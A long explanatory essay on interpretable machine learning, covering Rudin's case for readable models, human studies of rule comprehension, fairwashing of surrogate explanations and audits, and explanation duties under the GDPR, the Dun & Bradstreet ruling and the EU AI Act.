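In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models instead. The argument runs roughly as follows:

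1. An explanation added to a black box afterwards may not reflect how the black box works.
2. People affected by high-stakes decisions need an explanation that is true of the model that made them.
3. A model that people can read from the start need not be less accurate.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

The opening premise is clearly right about surrogates, as the loan surrogate with 98% fidelity shows. It does not hold for every extracted rule, since the subset method gives exact rules for the loan unit and a solver can prove a sufficient reason. But for large networks, such exact rules and proofs take a lot of computation or become unreadable. Gilpin and colleagues, whom Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite in reply to Rudin, would accept after-the-fact explanations if users are clearly warned about their limits. A warning may be enough for an engineer studying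 the model's general behaviour, but a refused applicant cannot tell from it whether the explanation is wrong in their own case.

Whether Rudin's claim about accuracy holds depends on the data. Saad and colleagues' tests on single packets of traffic partly support it. With 5,000 examples of each attack, a decision tree scored 0.881 and the neural network 0.863, so replacing the network with a tree would not have lowered the score. But a random forest, which has too many trees for anyone to read together, scored 0.995, so restricting the choice to readable models would have lowered the score by 11 points. The best version of DeepWeave, which is partly readable, scored 0.985. On the records of whole connections, the neural network beat the decision tree by 0.789 to 0.726.

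For images, the evidence is less favourable to Rudin. Koh and colleagues found that a concept bottleneck reduced accuracy only a little, but *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reports that such models often predict worse than standard image models, including when they use machine-made concept labels. Leandro's networks come closest to being fully readable, but most of their accuracies are too low for practical use.

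Readable models can also take more work to build and more time to run. The bird data set has 11,788 photographs, each labeled for 112 concepts, or about 1.3 million labels in all. When Park removed 70% of the labels from the training data, the new model's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 65.6%. CLIP can supply labels with less effort, but less reliably. DeepWeave takes about 278 microseconds to classify a connection, compared with 23 for a fast conventional model, although both first need about 332 microseconds to assemble the record. A fair comparison would also include the time needed to explain the black box. FAME took about 32 minutes to find a sufficient reason for one small photograph.

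The most serious difficulty for hybrids is the part that remains neural. If the three yes-or-no facts come from a form, the lender can fully satisfy Rudin by using "at least two of three" as the model. If a network has to read the facts from scanned documents, that network is still a black box, and Rudin's objection applies to any later explanation of it. A concept model has the more limited advantage that an applicant can compare "recent default" with the credit record and have a mistake corrected. This check finds wrong concepts but can miss a leaking one, because a score can be correct for its named concept and still carry other information into the decision.

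## Whether people understand the rules they are given

A rule set can match a network on every input and still not help a reader who misapplies it. Comprehensibility depends on the reader as well as the rules, so researchers have to measure it in people. Someone who understands the lender's rule "approve if at least two of the three conditions hold" can predict the decision for a new applicant. They can also spot a mistake, such as a model that rejects people who meet all three conditions, and work out that an applicant with only a clean record needs either a higher income or two years in the job.

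In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. When a reader uses rules extracted from a network to predict its decisions, the reader's mistakes add to those of the rules. Suppose the rules match a yes-or-no network for 90% of applicants and a reader applies them correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the reader predicts the network's decision correctly for only 82% of applicants. This includes the 81% for whom both the rules and the reader are right (0.9 × 0.9) and the 1% for whom their errors cancel out (0.1 × 0.1).

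Preferring a model is different from understanding it. Fürnkranz and colleagues use "plausibility" for how likely a user is to accept a model. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days is very easy to apply, but few people would accept it. Trust, the willingness to rely on a model's output, is different from both, and more trust is not always better. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 study of clinical decision aids in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

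### Tables, trees and rules

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of presenting a model: decision tables, binary decision trees, if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features, such as "2A + 2B + C is at least 3". People who worked with decision tables answered questions more accurately, faster and with more confidence, and afterwards they voted tables the easiest to use.

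The advantage probably holds only for small models, because each added yes-or-no condition doubles the length of a full table unless many rows can be merged.

Other comparisons of formats have had mixed results. Lage and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. They also cite a 2016 experiment in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from an unordered set of rules than from a rule list. In a rule list, each rule applies only if no earlier rule does, so a reader has to keep track of the order.

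### Longer rule sets and new terms

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They wrote rules about the needs of imaginary aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Three of the six experiments were about food and three were about medicines. With the rules in front of them, participants answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation was right, and whether changing one fact would change that answer.

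The table shows the average time that each change to the rules added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Range tested | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 2 or 5 terms | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 2 to 5 appearances | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

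A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. A lender might define "settled" as "no recent default and two years in the job" and then use "settled" in several rules. New concepts had a statistically clear effect in both settings. Lines and output terms had a clear effect in only one, and repetition had no clear effect in either. The difference between concepts and lines is partly due to the study's design, because readers had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply.

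Naming the concepts slowed people down by 8 seconds on the food questions and 13 seconds on the medicine questions, compared with rules that spelled out the whole combination each time. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. The result is a bad sign for methods such as xDNN(ASP), whose programs keep a separate definition for each condition on a hidden unit. Names that people already know may slow them less. In a 2016 study that Lage and colleagues cite, recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people predict a program's output faster.

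None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The kind of question mattered more. Judging the effect of a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting the output, and the odds of a correct answer were roughly 30% to 80% lower, depending on the experiment. Refused applicants face this harder question when they try to work out what would have got them the loan.

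Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, excluding nearly all the others because they failed the practice questions. Many of these people were probably rushing to collect their payment, but some may have found the rules too hard. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules, whereas a lender cannot select its applicants for that ability.

### Preferring the longer rule

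Developers often assume that people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with 158 pairs of rules about road deaths, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that applied to a similar number of cases. Across five experiments, 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada gave nearly 3,000 judgments. To test the effect of length, the researchers asked them which rule seemed more plausible, without requiring them to check whether either was correct.

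People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they slightly preferred longer ones. Two rules from the mushroom data illustrate a possible reason. The rule "poisonous if the smell is foul" covers 2,160 mushrooms, and a rule with five conditions, on the veil, gills, bruising, rings and stalk, covers 2,192. Neither rule covers an edible mushroom. The first is much quicker to apply, but the second gives a fuller picture of a poisonous mushroom, and Fürnkranz and colleagues find such rules more convincing.

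A developer who chooses between explanations by asking users which they like may therefore pick a longer one that is no easier to use. Ratings of difficulty are more informative. Participants in the alien experiments rated rule sets with more lines and more concepts as harder to use, and they also took longer to answer with them.

### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it well. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear formula, not a set of rules, and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the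 model used either two features or eight. Almost all the apartments and predictions were the same across these versions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so what people say about their trust may not match what they do. The second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

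The most surprising result came from an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The formula shows that the model raises the price for extra bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms, but few people seem to have used this to spot the error.

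The third experiment did not show this harm. In it, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have drawn their attention to the odd layout. The fourth experiment tested attention directly. Without a warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups no longer differed significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

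So people who understand a model well enough to predict its output may still not notice when it is wrong. It is uncertain whether the same happens with rules. "Add $350,000 per bathroom" is about as easy to read as a short rule, but these experiments did not include one. Either way, a lender could easily guard against the problem by flagging unusual applications and asking staff for their own view before showing them the model's.

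### How people misread rules

Readers can also misunderstand a correct rule in predictable ways. *A Review of Possible Effects of Cognitive Biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes twenty psychological effects that could distort how people interpret rules.

People can misread even the word "and" in a rule. In "we invited friends and colleagues", it adds two groups together, whereas in a rule it keeps only the people who belong to both. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which about a quarter of participants read "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as covering everyone in either group. Someone who reads the lender's rule "approve if good income and no recent default" this way will think it covers six of the eight kinds of applicant, when it covers two. If the lender adds "and two years in the job", the rule covers only one kind, but the same reader will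 think it covers seven. This misreading would make longer rules seem to cover more cases, which may be one reason people sometimes prefer them.

Another error is to reverse a rule. Everyone with a good income and a clean record gets the loan, but only two of the four approved kinds of applicant have both. A reader who reverses this rule mistakes a sufficient reason for a necessary one, and may not apply if they lack one of the two.

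People also pay too little attention to how much evidence supports a rule. Kliegr and colleagues compare two rules about films. The first is right for 80% of the films it covers and the second for 90%, but the first covers ten times as many films. If the first is right for 80 out of 100 films and the second for 9 out of 10, the second looks better but its accuracy is much less certain. A rule that is really right 70% of the time would get 9 or more out of 10 right about 15% of the time, but 80 or more out of 100 only about 2% of the time. Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing counts instead of percentages, because people make fewer errors of judgment with counts.

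Most of this evidence comes from general psychology, and Kliegr and colleagues say that researchers still need to test it on rules from machine learning. The effects may also be weaker when readers care more about the answer. In one experiment they cite, 58% of people judged a combination of two facts more likely than one of them alone, but the share fell to 33% when people were paid for correct answers. A loan applicant might likewise read more carefully than a volunteer in a laboratory.

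### How many rules a reader can use

None of these experiments establishes a maximum number of rules. Nor does the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which developers sometimes cite, because readers with the rules in front of them don't need to memorise them. The people Lage and colleagues tested managed ten lines, or four lines and five new concepts, without a clear loss of accuracy.

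Many extracted rule sets are far longer. At about one second per line, the 77 rules that AXSGC produced for the Cora papers would take over a minute longer to use than ten lines, and ECLAIRE's 1,485 rules for neutrinos would take about 25 minutes. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the tested range, and people would probably make more mistakes or give up.

There is even less evidence on how the number of conditions in a rule affects understanding. In their main experiments, Lage and colleagues varied the length of the outputs but not of the conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rules people found plausible but did not ask whether people could apply them. It is therefore unclear how well an applicant could use one of the nine-condition rules that the solver produced for German credit.

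The studies disagree about whether people answer less accurately when a model is larger. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the 2011 comparison of tables, trees and rules found that people generally answered larger models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence, though the pattern was weaker in some parts of the study. They also report that Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, found a clear relationship between the complexity of a decision tree and how easily people could interpret it. The alien experiments found slower answers but no clear loss of accuracy. The instructions may explain much of this, because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed. In their pilot studies, people were much less accurate when asked to answer quickly or given a time limit. People under time pressure, such as a loan officer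 with a queue of customers, may therefore cope with fewer rules than an auditor with more time.

Prior knowledge may also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study of 100 students which found that larger models can seem more interpretable. The students compared models about labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and contact lenses, which they were not. The alien experiments deliberately removed prior knowledge, so they cannot show how an expert would use rules about a familiar subject. Stan and colleagues recommend testing explanations on users, or with procedures designed for auditors, before relying on them in high-stakes decisions. A lender could start by giving its staff the rules and some old applications, and counting how often the staff correctly predict the model's decision.

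## Rules that match a model and still mislead

A lender whose model treats one group of applicants worse than another has a reason to look for rules that make the model seem fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and defined it as "promoting the false perception" that a model respects some ethical values. Many rule sets match a model about equally well, so the lender can choose one that makes the model look fair and lose little fidelity.

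Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Rules that match the model, except that they refuse ten of the approved men and approve ten of the refused women, approve 50% of each group. They differ from the model on 20 of the 200 applicants, so their fidelity is 90%.

When one group is small, rules can hide a gap while disagreeing with the model on fewer decisions, because each changed decision moves that group's approval rate further. The smallest share of decisions that must change to hide a gap is the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of applicants. If women were 10% of applicants, rules could hide the whole 20-point gap with a fidelity of 98%.

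### Searching for a flattering rule list

Aïvodji and colleagues imagined a company that must explain its decisions to a group of people who have complained. They trained a random forest on each of two data sets. One forest predicted which people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted which of about 6,000 offenders in Florida would reoffend. They then looked for fairer-looking rules:

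1. Label each person in the complaining group with the forest's decision.
2. Find the rule list with the lowest value of (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.
3. Forbid one of the conditions in that list and search again, which gives a different list. Continue until there are 50 lists.
4. Repeat the search for 12 combinations of β and λ. Keep the lists with at most half the forest's unfairness and choose the one with the highest fidelity.

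Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the forest give different predictions. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. A higher β gives more weight in the search to making the list look fair and less to matching the forest.

| Data set | Groups compared | Forest: unfairness | Rule list: unfairness | Rule list: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
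| Adult | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white offenders | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The Adult result is more worrying than the reoffending one. The reoffending list is a poor explanation because it contradicts the forest for a quarter of the people. An auditor would have little reason to suspect the Adult list, which scored 90.8%, because State and colleagues' tree with up to eight rules, which nobody had built to deceive, matched another model of the Adult data for 92.1% of people. Some of that fidelity is easy to achieve, though, because about three-quarters of people in the data earn $50,000 or less. A list that predicted this for everyone would have no unfairness and would probably match the forest at least three-quarters of the time.

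Aïvodji and colleagues also ran an auditing tool that ranks features by influence. In the Adult data, gender ranked second in the forest and last in the rule list. In the reoffending data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth. An auditor who applied the tool only to the rules would have missed the problem.

Explaining single decisions was even easier. The search covered 2,634 women and 285 Black offenders who had received unfavourable decisions and whose nearest neighbours the forest had treated unequally. With β at 0.9, it found a suitable list for each of them. In the Adult data, these lists gave men and women in each neighbourhood equal rates of positive predictions. But the requirement for agreement was very weak, because each list had to match the forest's decision only for the person who complained.

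### New people and new models

Rules tailored to one group of complainants might fail for another. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four data sets with four kinds of model, including a deep neural network. As surrogates, they fitted rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which add up weighted features. Their main figures are for logistic regression. Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on reoffending.

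The credit card figure is less alarming than it looks, because the models' approval rates for men and women differed by only two or three percentage points. On the reoffending data, the gap between racial groups was 24 to 28 points, and hiding half of it reduced fidelity more.

The surrogates did about as well on people whose data the researchers had held back. An auditor therefore can't rely on testing the rules on a second group to expose those that make a model look better than it is.

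Many surrogates also transferred to other models. One that matched a neural network for 95% of people in the Adult dataset matched three other models for 93% to 95%. This is expected if the models mostly agree. If a surrogate differs from the old model on 5% of people, and the new model also differs from the old one on 5%, the surrogate can differ from the new model on at most 10%. A company could therefore update its model and keep the same flattering explanation, although some transfers failed.

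Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that auditors calculate how much unfairness varies among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If both fair and unfair surrogates can match a model's decisions for 95% of people, a fair surrogate is no evidence that the model is fair. The range of unfairness was wider on the Adult dataset than on the reoffending data.

### Bail rules without race or gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading rules change people's minds. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

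Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that did the opposite. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was itself a set of rules, so the researchers could show it to students and measure how many trusted it after seeing how it worked.

They explained the model with an adapted version of MUSE, the rule-extraction method that Lakkaraju and colleagues later used in their tests of population shifts. For the most misleading explanation, they deleted every candidate condition that mentioned race or gender and made the search favor explanations that included the facts students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of three explanations, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

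| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Most misleading explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students read each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be chance, but the difference between 9% and 88% is much too large to be. Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, and the students' written reasons are consistent with this. The instructions included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most students who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

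The remaining six students could ask for different explanations, such as one broken down by race or gender. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish a remedy, but the result suggests that readers should be able to choose what they ask about.

### Leaving out a feature and hiding its effect

The bail rules hide which facts the model uses, while the fairwashed rule lists hide how differently the model treats two groups, so an auditor needs different tests for the two problems.

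Rules can leave out race and still match a model that uses it if other facts, such as a postcode, reveal race. Fidelity can even be perfect if one of those facts is perfectly correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani give a bound on the disagreement in less extreme cases. Suppose the best unrestricted rules differ from the model on 1% of people, and the best model without race differs from the original on 2%. If leaving race out of the rules for this second model doesn't reduce their fidelity to it, the best rules without race differ from the original model on at most 1% + 2 × 2% = 5% of people.

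The absence of race from the rules is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it. An auditor with access to the model could change only the recorded race and see whether the decision changes. If it never does, the rules correctly omit race, but the model may still approve the two groups at different rates because of the postcode.

Rules with perfect fidelity reproduce the model's approval rate for each group, so anyone who calculates those rates from the rules will see any gap between groups. If the rules show no gap when the model has one, they must contradict the model's decisions for some applicants, and comparing the two sets of decisions can reveal this.

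### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations made after the fact are unsuitable for disputes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A refused applicant may use an explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank prefers one that nobody can contest.
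2. The bank chooses the explanation method and its settings.
3. Several explanations of the same decision are defensible, and none is uniquely correct.
4. The applicant cannot check the explanation.
5. The applicant therefore cannot rely on it to contest the decision or to do better next time.

They do not object to such explanations where everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model.

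The bank can influence an explanation by choosing the method that produces it. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same person and the same model, the methods identified different features as most important. The bank's choice of model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes data set, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their feature scores could differ even for a person who received the same prediction from both. A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the method and its settings, but could hardly prescribe every choice that shapes the model.

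Good evidence also supports the claim that several answers are defensible. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

These experiments covered feature scores and counterfactuals, but the point also applies to rules. For instance, when an applicant meets all three loan conditions, the lender can give whichever of the three sufficient reasons is most convenient. Each reason is still provably true, and a rule that the model's outputs contradict is false, so the lack of a single correct explanation does not make every explanation arbitrary.

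An applicant usually sees one decision and one explanation, which is far too little to check the explanation, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's results on auditing confirm. An examiner who can query the model can check a great deal, but Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. This seems right for discrimination, because the examiner can measure approval rates without any rules, but it goes too far for other purposes. The examiner can use a rule to decide what to test, and a single query can show that the lender's stated reason is false.

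### Comparing errors between groups

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues) proposes a test for auditors who cannot query the model. The auditor needs the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the ability to run the company's rules.

Fidelity for each group may not be enough. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the flattering rules match the model for 90% of each group. The errors go in opposite directions, however:

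| Share whom the rules approve | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Among those the model approves | 83% | 100% |
| Among those the model refuses | 0% | 17% |

The test, FRAUD-Detect, calculates these rates for each group and combines the differences into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds a threshold. On the reoffending data, the divergence quadrupled when decision trees that imitated a random forest were made half as unfair.

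Honest rules can also understate unfairness. If the rules approve a share T of those the model approves and a share F of those it refuses, and both shares are the same in each group, then

gap in the rules = gap in the model × (T − F)

A model might approve one group 20 percentage points more often than another. If the rules approve 95% of the cases the model approves and 5% of those it rejects, they show a gap of 18 points. If those rates are 75% and 25%, the rules show a gap of only 10 points. A test that compares the rules' error rates between groups doesn't detect this, because the rates are the same in both. An auditor should therefore also require a minimum fidelity.

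How much unfairness a cheat can hide also depends on the test's threshold. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues considered a hypothetical cheat who knew everything about the test and had a model with a gap of 0.214. At a threshold of 0.2, the cheat could present a surrogate with no gap and escape detection. At the stricter threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that escaped was 0.107, so the cheat could still hide half the unfairness, although they describe the test as robust.

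Lower thresholds leave less room for cheating, but honest companies may then be accused of it. Balagopalan and colleagues found an 8.1-point difference in fidelity between the sexes in a decision tree for intensive-care patients that nobody had built to deceive. They measured fidelity by how well the tree reproduced the model's ranking of patients. The test also cannot detect when rules with perfect fidelity omit race, because such rules have no errors to compare.

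### Querying the model independently

Direct queries avoid the problem of flattering rules, but a company that recognises the auditor's queries can change its answers. This is now also called *fairwashing*, for example in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the results.

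A company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing only two answers out of 400, if the queries are divided equally between two groups. To detect such changes, the auditor can include some queries whose true answers it knows, perhaps from the company's public service. If the company has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each of these queries, the auditor will catch the two changes only about 2% of the time with five of them and about 18% of the time with 50.

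Godinot and colleagues therefore hide the audit cases inside a larger set. The company labels every case, and the auditor retrieves a random selection of the labels through a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal to the company which ones were chosen. In simulations with credit, reoffending and hate-speech data, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance stayed very low for hate speech, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases.

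The larger set helps because a company that doesn't know the selection must allow for bad luck and change more answers than the average selection requires. Size alone doesn't help, because detection depends on the share of answers that the company changes. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many changes would be enough to pass reliably. A company willing to risk failing could change fewer, so the real improvement may be smaller.

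Other work uses information from outside the audit. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, the auditor compares the answers with its own labelled data, which it must keep secret from the company. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests the answers for inconsistencies. On the Adult dataset, this test detected random changes 80% of the time and shifts in scores 57% of the time.

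An auditor should also be careful about who supplies the test cases. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines ways to doctor a sample so that one group's approval rate is at least 80% of the other's. On the Adult dataset, the doctored samples diverged from the original by only 0.02 to 0.03 when compared on group and decision alone. When compared on all the features, the samples from five of the eight methods had an infinite divergence, which would expose them at once, but those from the other three still looked almost normal.

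### Proofs about the deployed model

Cryptography can also prevent a company from explaining one model while using another. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the company publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, the company sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from those weights. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

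The explanations come from LIME, which samples points at random, so a dishonest lender could normally repeat the sampling until it liked the result. ExpProof prevents this by generating the points from two random numbers, one from the lender and one from the applicant. For small neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

This largely answers the complaint that the applicant cannot check anything, and a public standard for the settings would limit the lender's choice of explanation. But ExpProof does not cover rules, and a correctly calculated explanation can still be a poor description of the model. Yadav and colleagues' method proves that the lender followed the procedure, not that the model is fair. Godinot and colleagues list other cryptographic methods that certify fairness directly, including one that checks the data a model receives in use.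 These methods need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computation, so they are most likely to work where a regulator can demand them.

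## What European law requires of an explanation

A company has little reason to let outsiders check its explanations unless the law requires it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, sets duties for companies that build or use AI systems. Neither law prescribes a form of explanation or a minimum fidelity, so a lender has to work out from the wording whether a set of rules would satisfy each duty.

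### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

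Under the right of access in Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 12 requires the company to answer concisely and in plain language.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU largely rejected the argument that a credit agency can avoid these rights because it only calculates a score and the bank makes the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that automated credit scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The Court did not settle how much the agency then has to explain.

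### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything else. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the information it had given her did not satisfy the GDPR. The agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

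CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court. That court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency owed her at least four things:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

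The Vienna court had noticed that the agency's account appeared to be false. The score the agency sent CK indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if companies could give incorrect information. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to contain.

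### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025. It began with the wording, which varies between languages. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian, and "significant" in Spanish and Polish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version uses a word for principles.

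The Court held that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It added several details:

- A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step. Neither is concise and intelligible.
- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used.
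- However complex the calculation is, the company still has to explain it.
- A national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

The last point is a suggestion, so other methods are possible. According to the Court, the whole duty exists because people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding what led to it.

The Court also said that if the agency had prepared a separate credit profile for the phone operator, CK could demand to see it. If that profile gave a different result from the "equal weighting" score, the agency had to explain the procedure that produced the real result.

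But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. The Vienna court had asked about a right to enough information to verify the explanation independently, and the Court's answer did not include one. CK is entitled to a true explanation but may have to rely on someone else to check it.

The ruling on trade secrets makes such a check possible. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because authorities have to weigh the interests case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. An authority can also demand all the information it needs for its work, so it could compare a lender's stated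 rule with the model.

### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to explanations.

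| Article | Who has the duty | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events in logs throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | The system is transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

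The logs under Article 12 are for identifying risks and monitoring how the system works. Article 13 requires instructions for use that help the deployer, rather than the applicant, understand the system. The instructions must, "where applicable", describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output and overrule it.

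Article 86 is the only provision of the EU AI Act that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which staff play a real part. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills the gap that the GDPR leaves for such decisions.

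### Which duties apply in late 2026

The EU AI Act was originally due to apply in general from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

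Articles 12, 13 and 14 are in Section 2 of that chapter, so a lender's credit model does not have to comply with them until December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment did not change the Act's core obligations, so the duties are not much less demanding than before.

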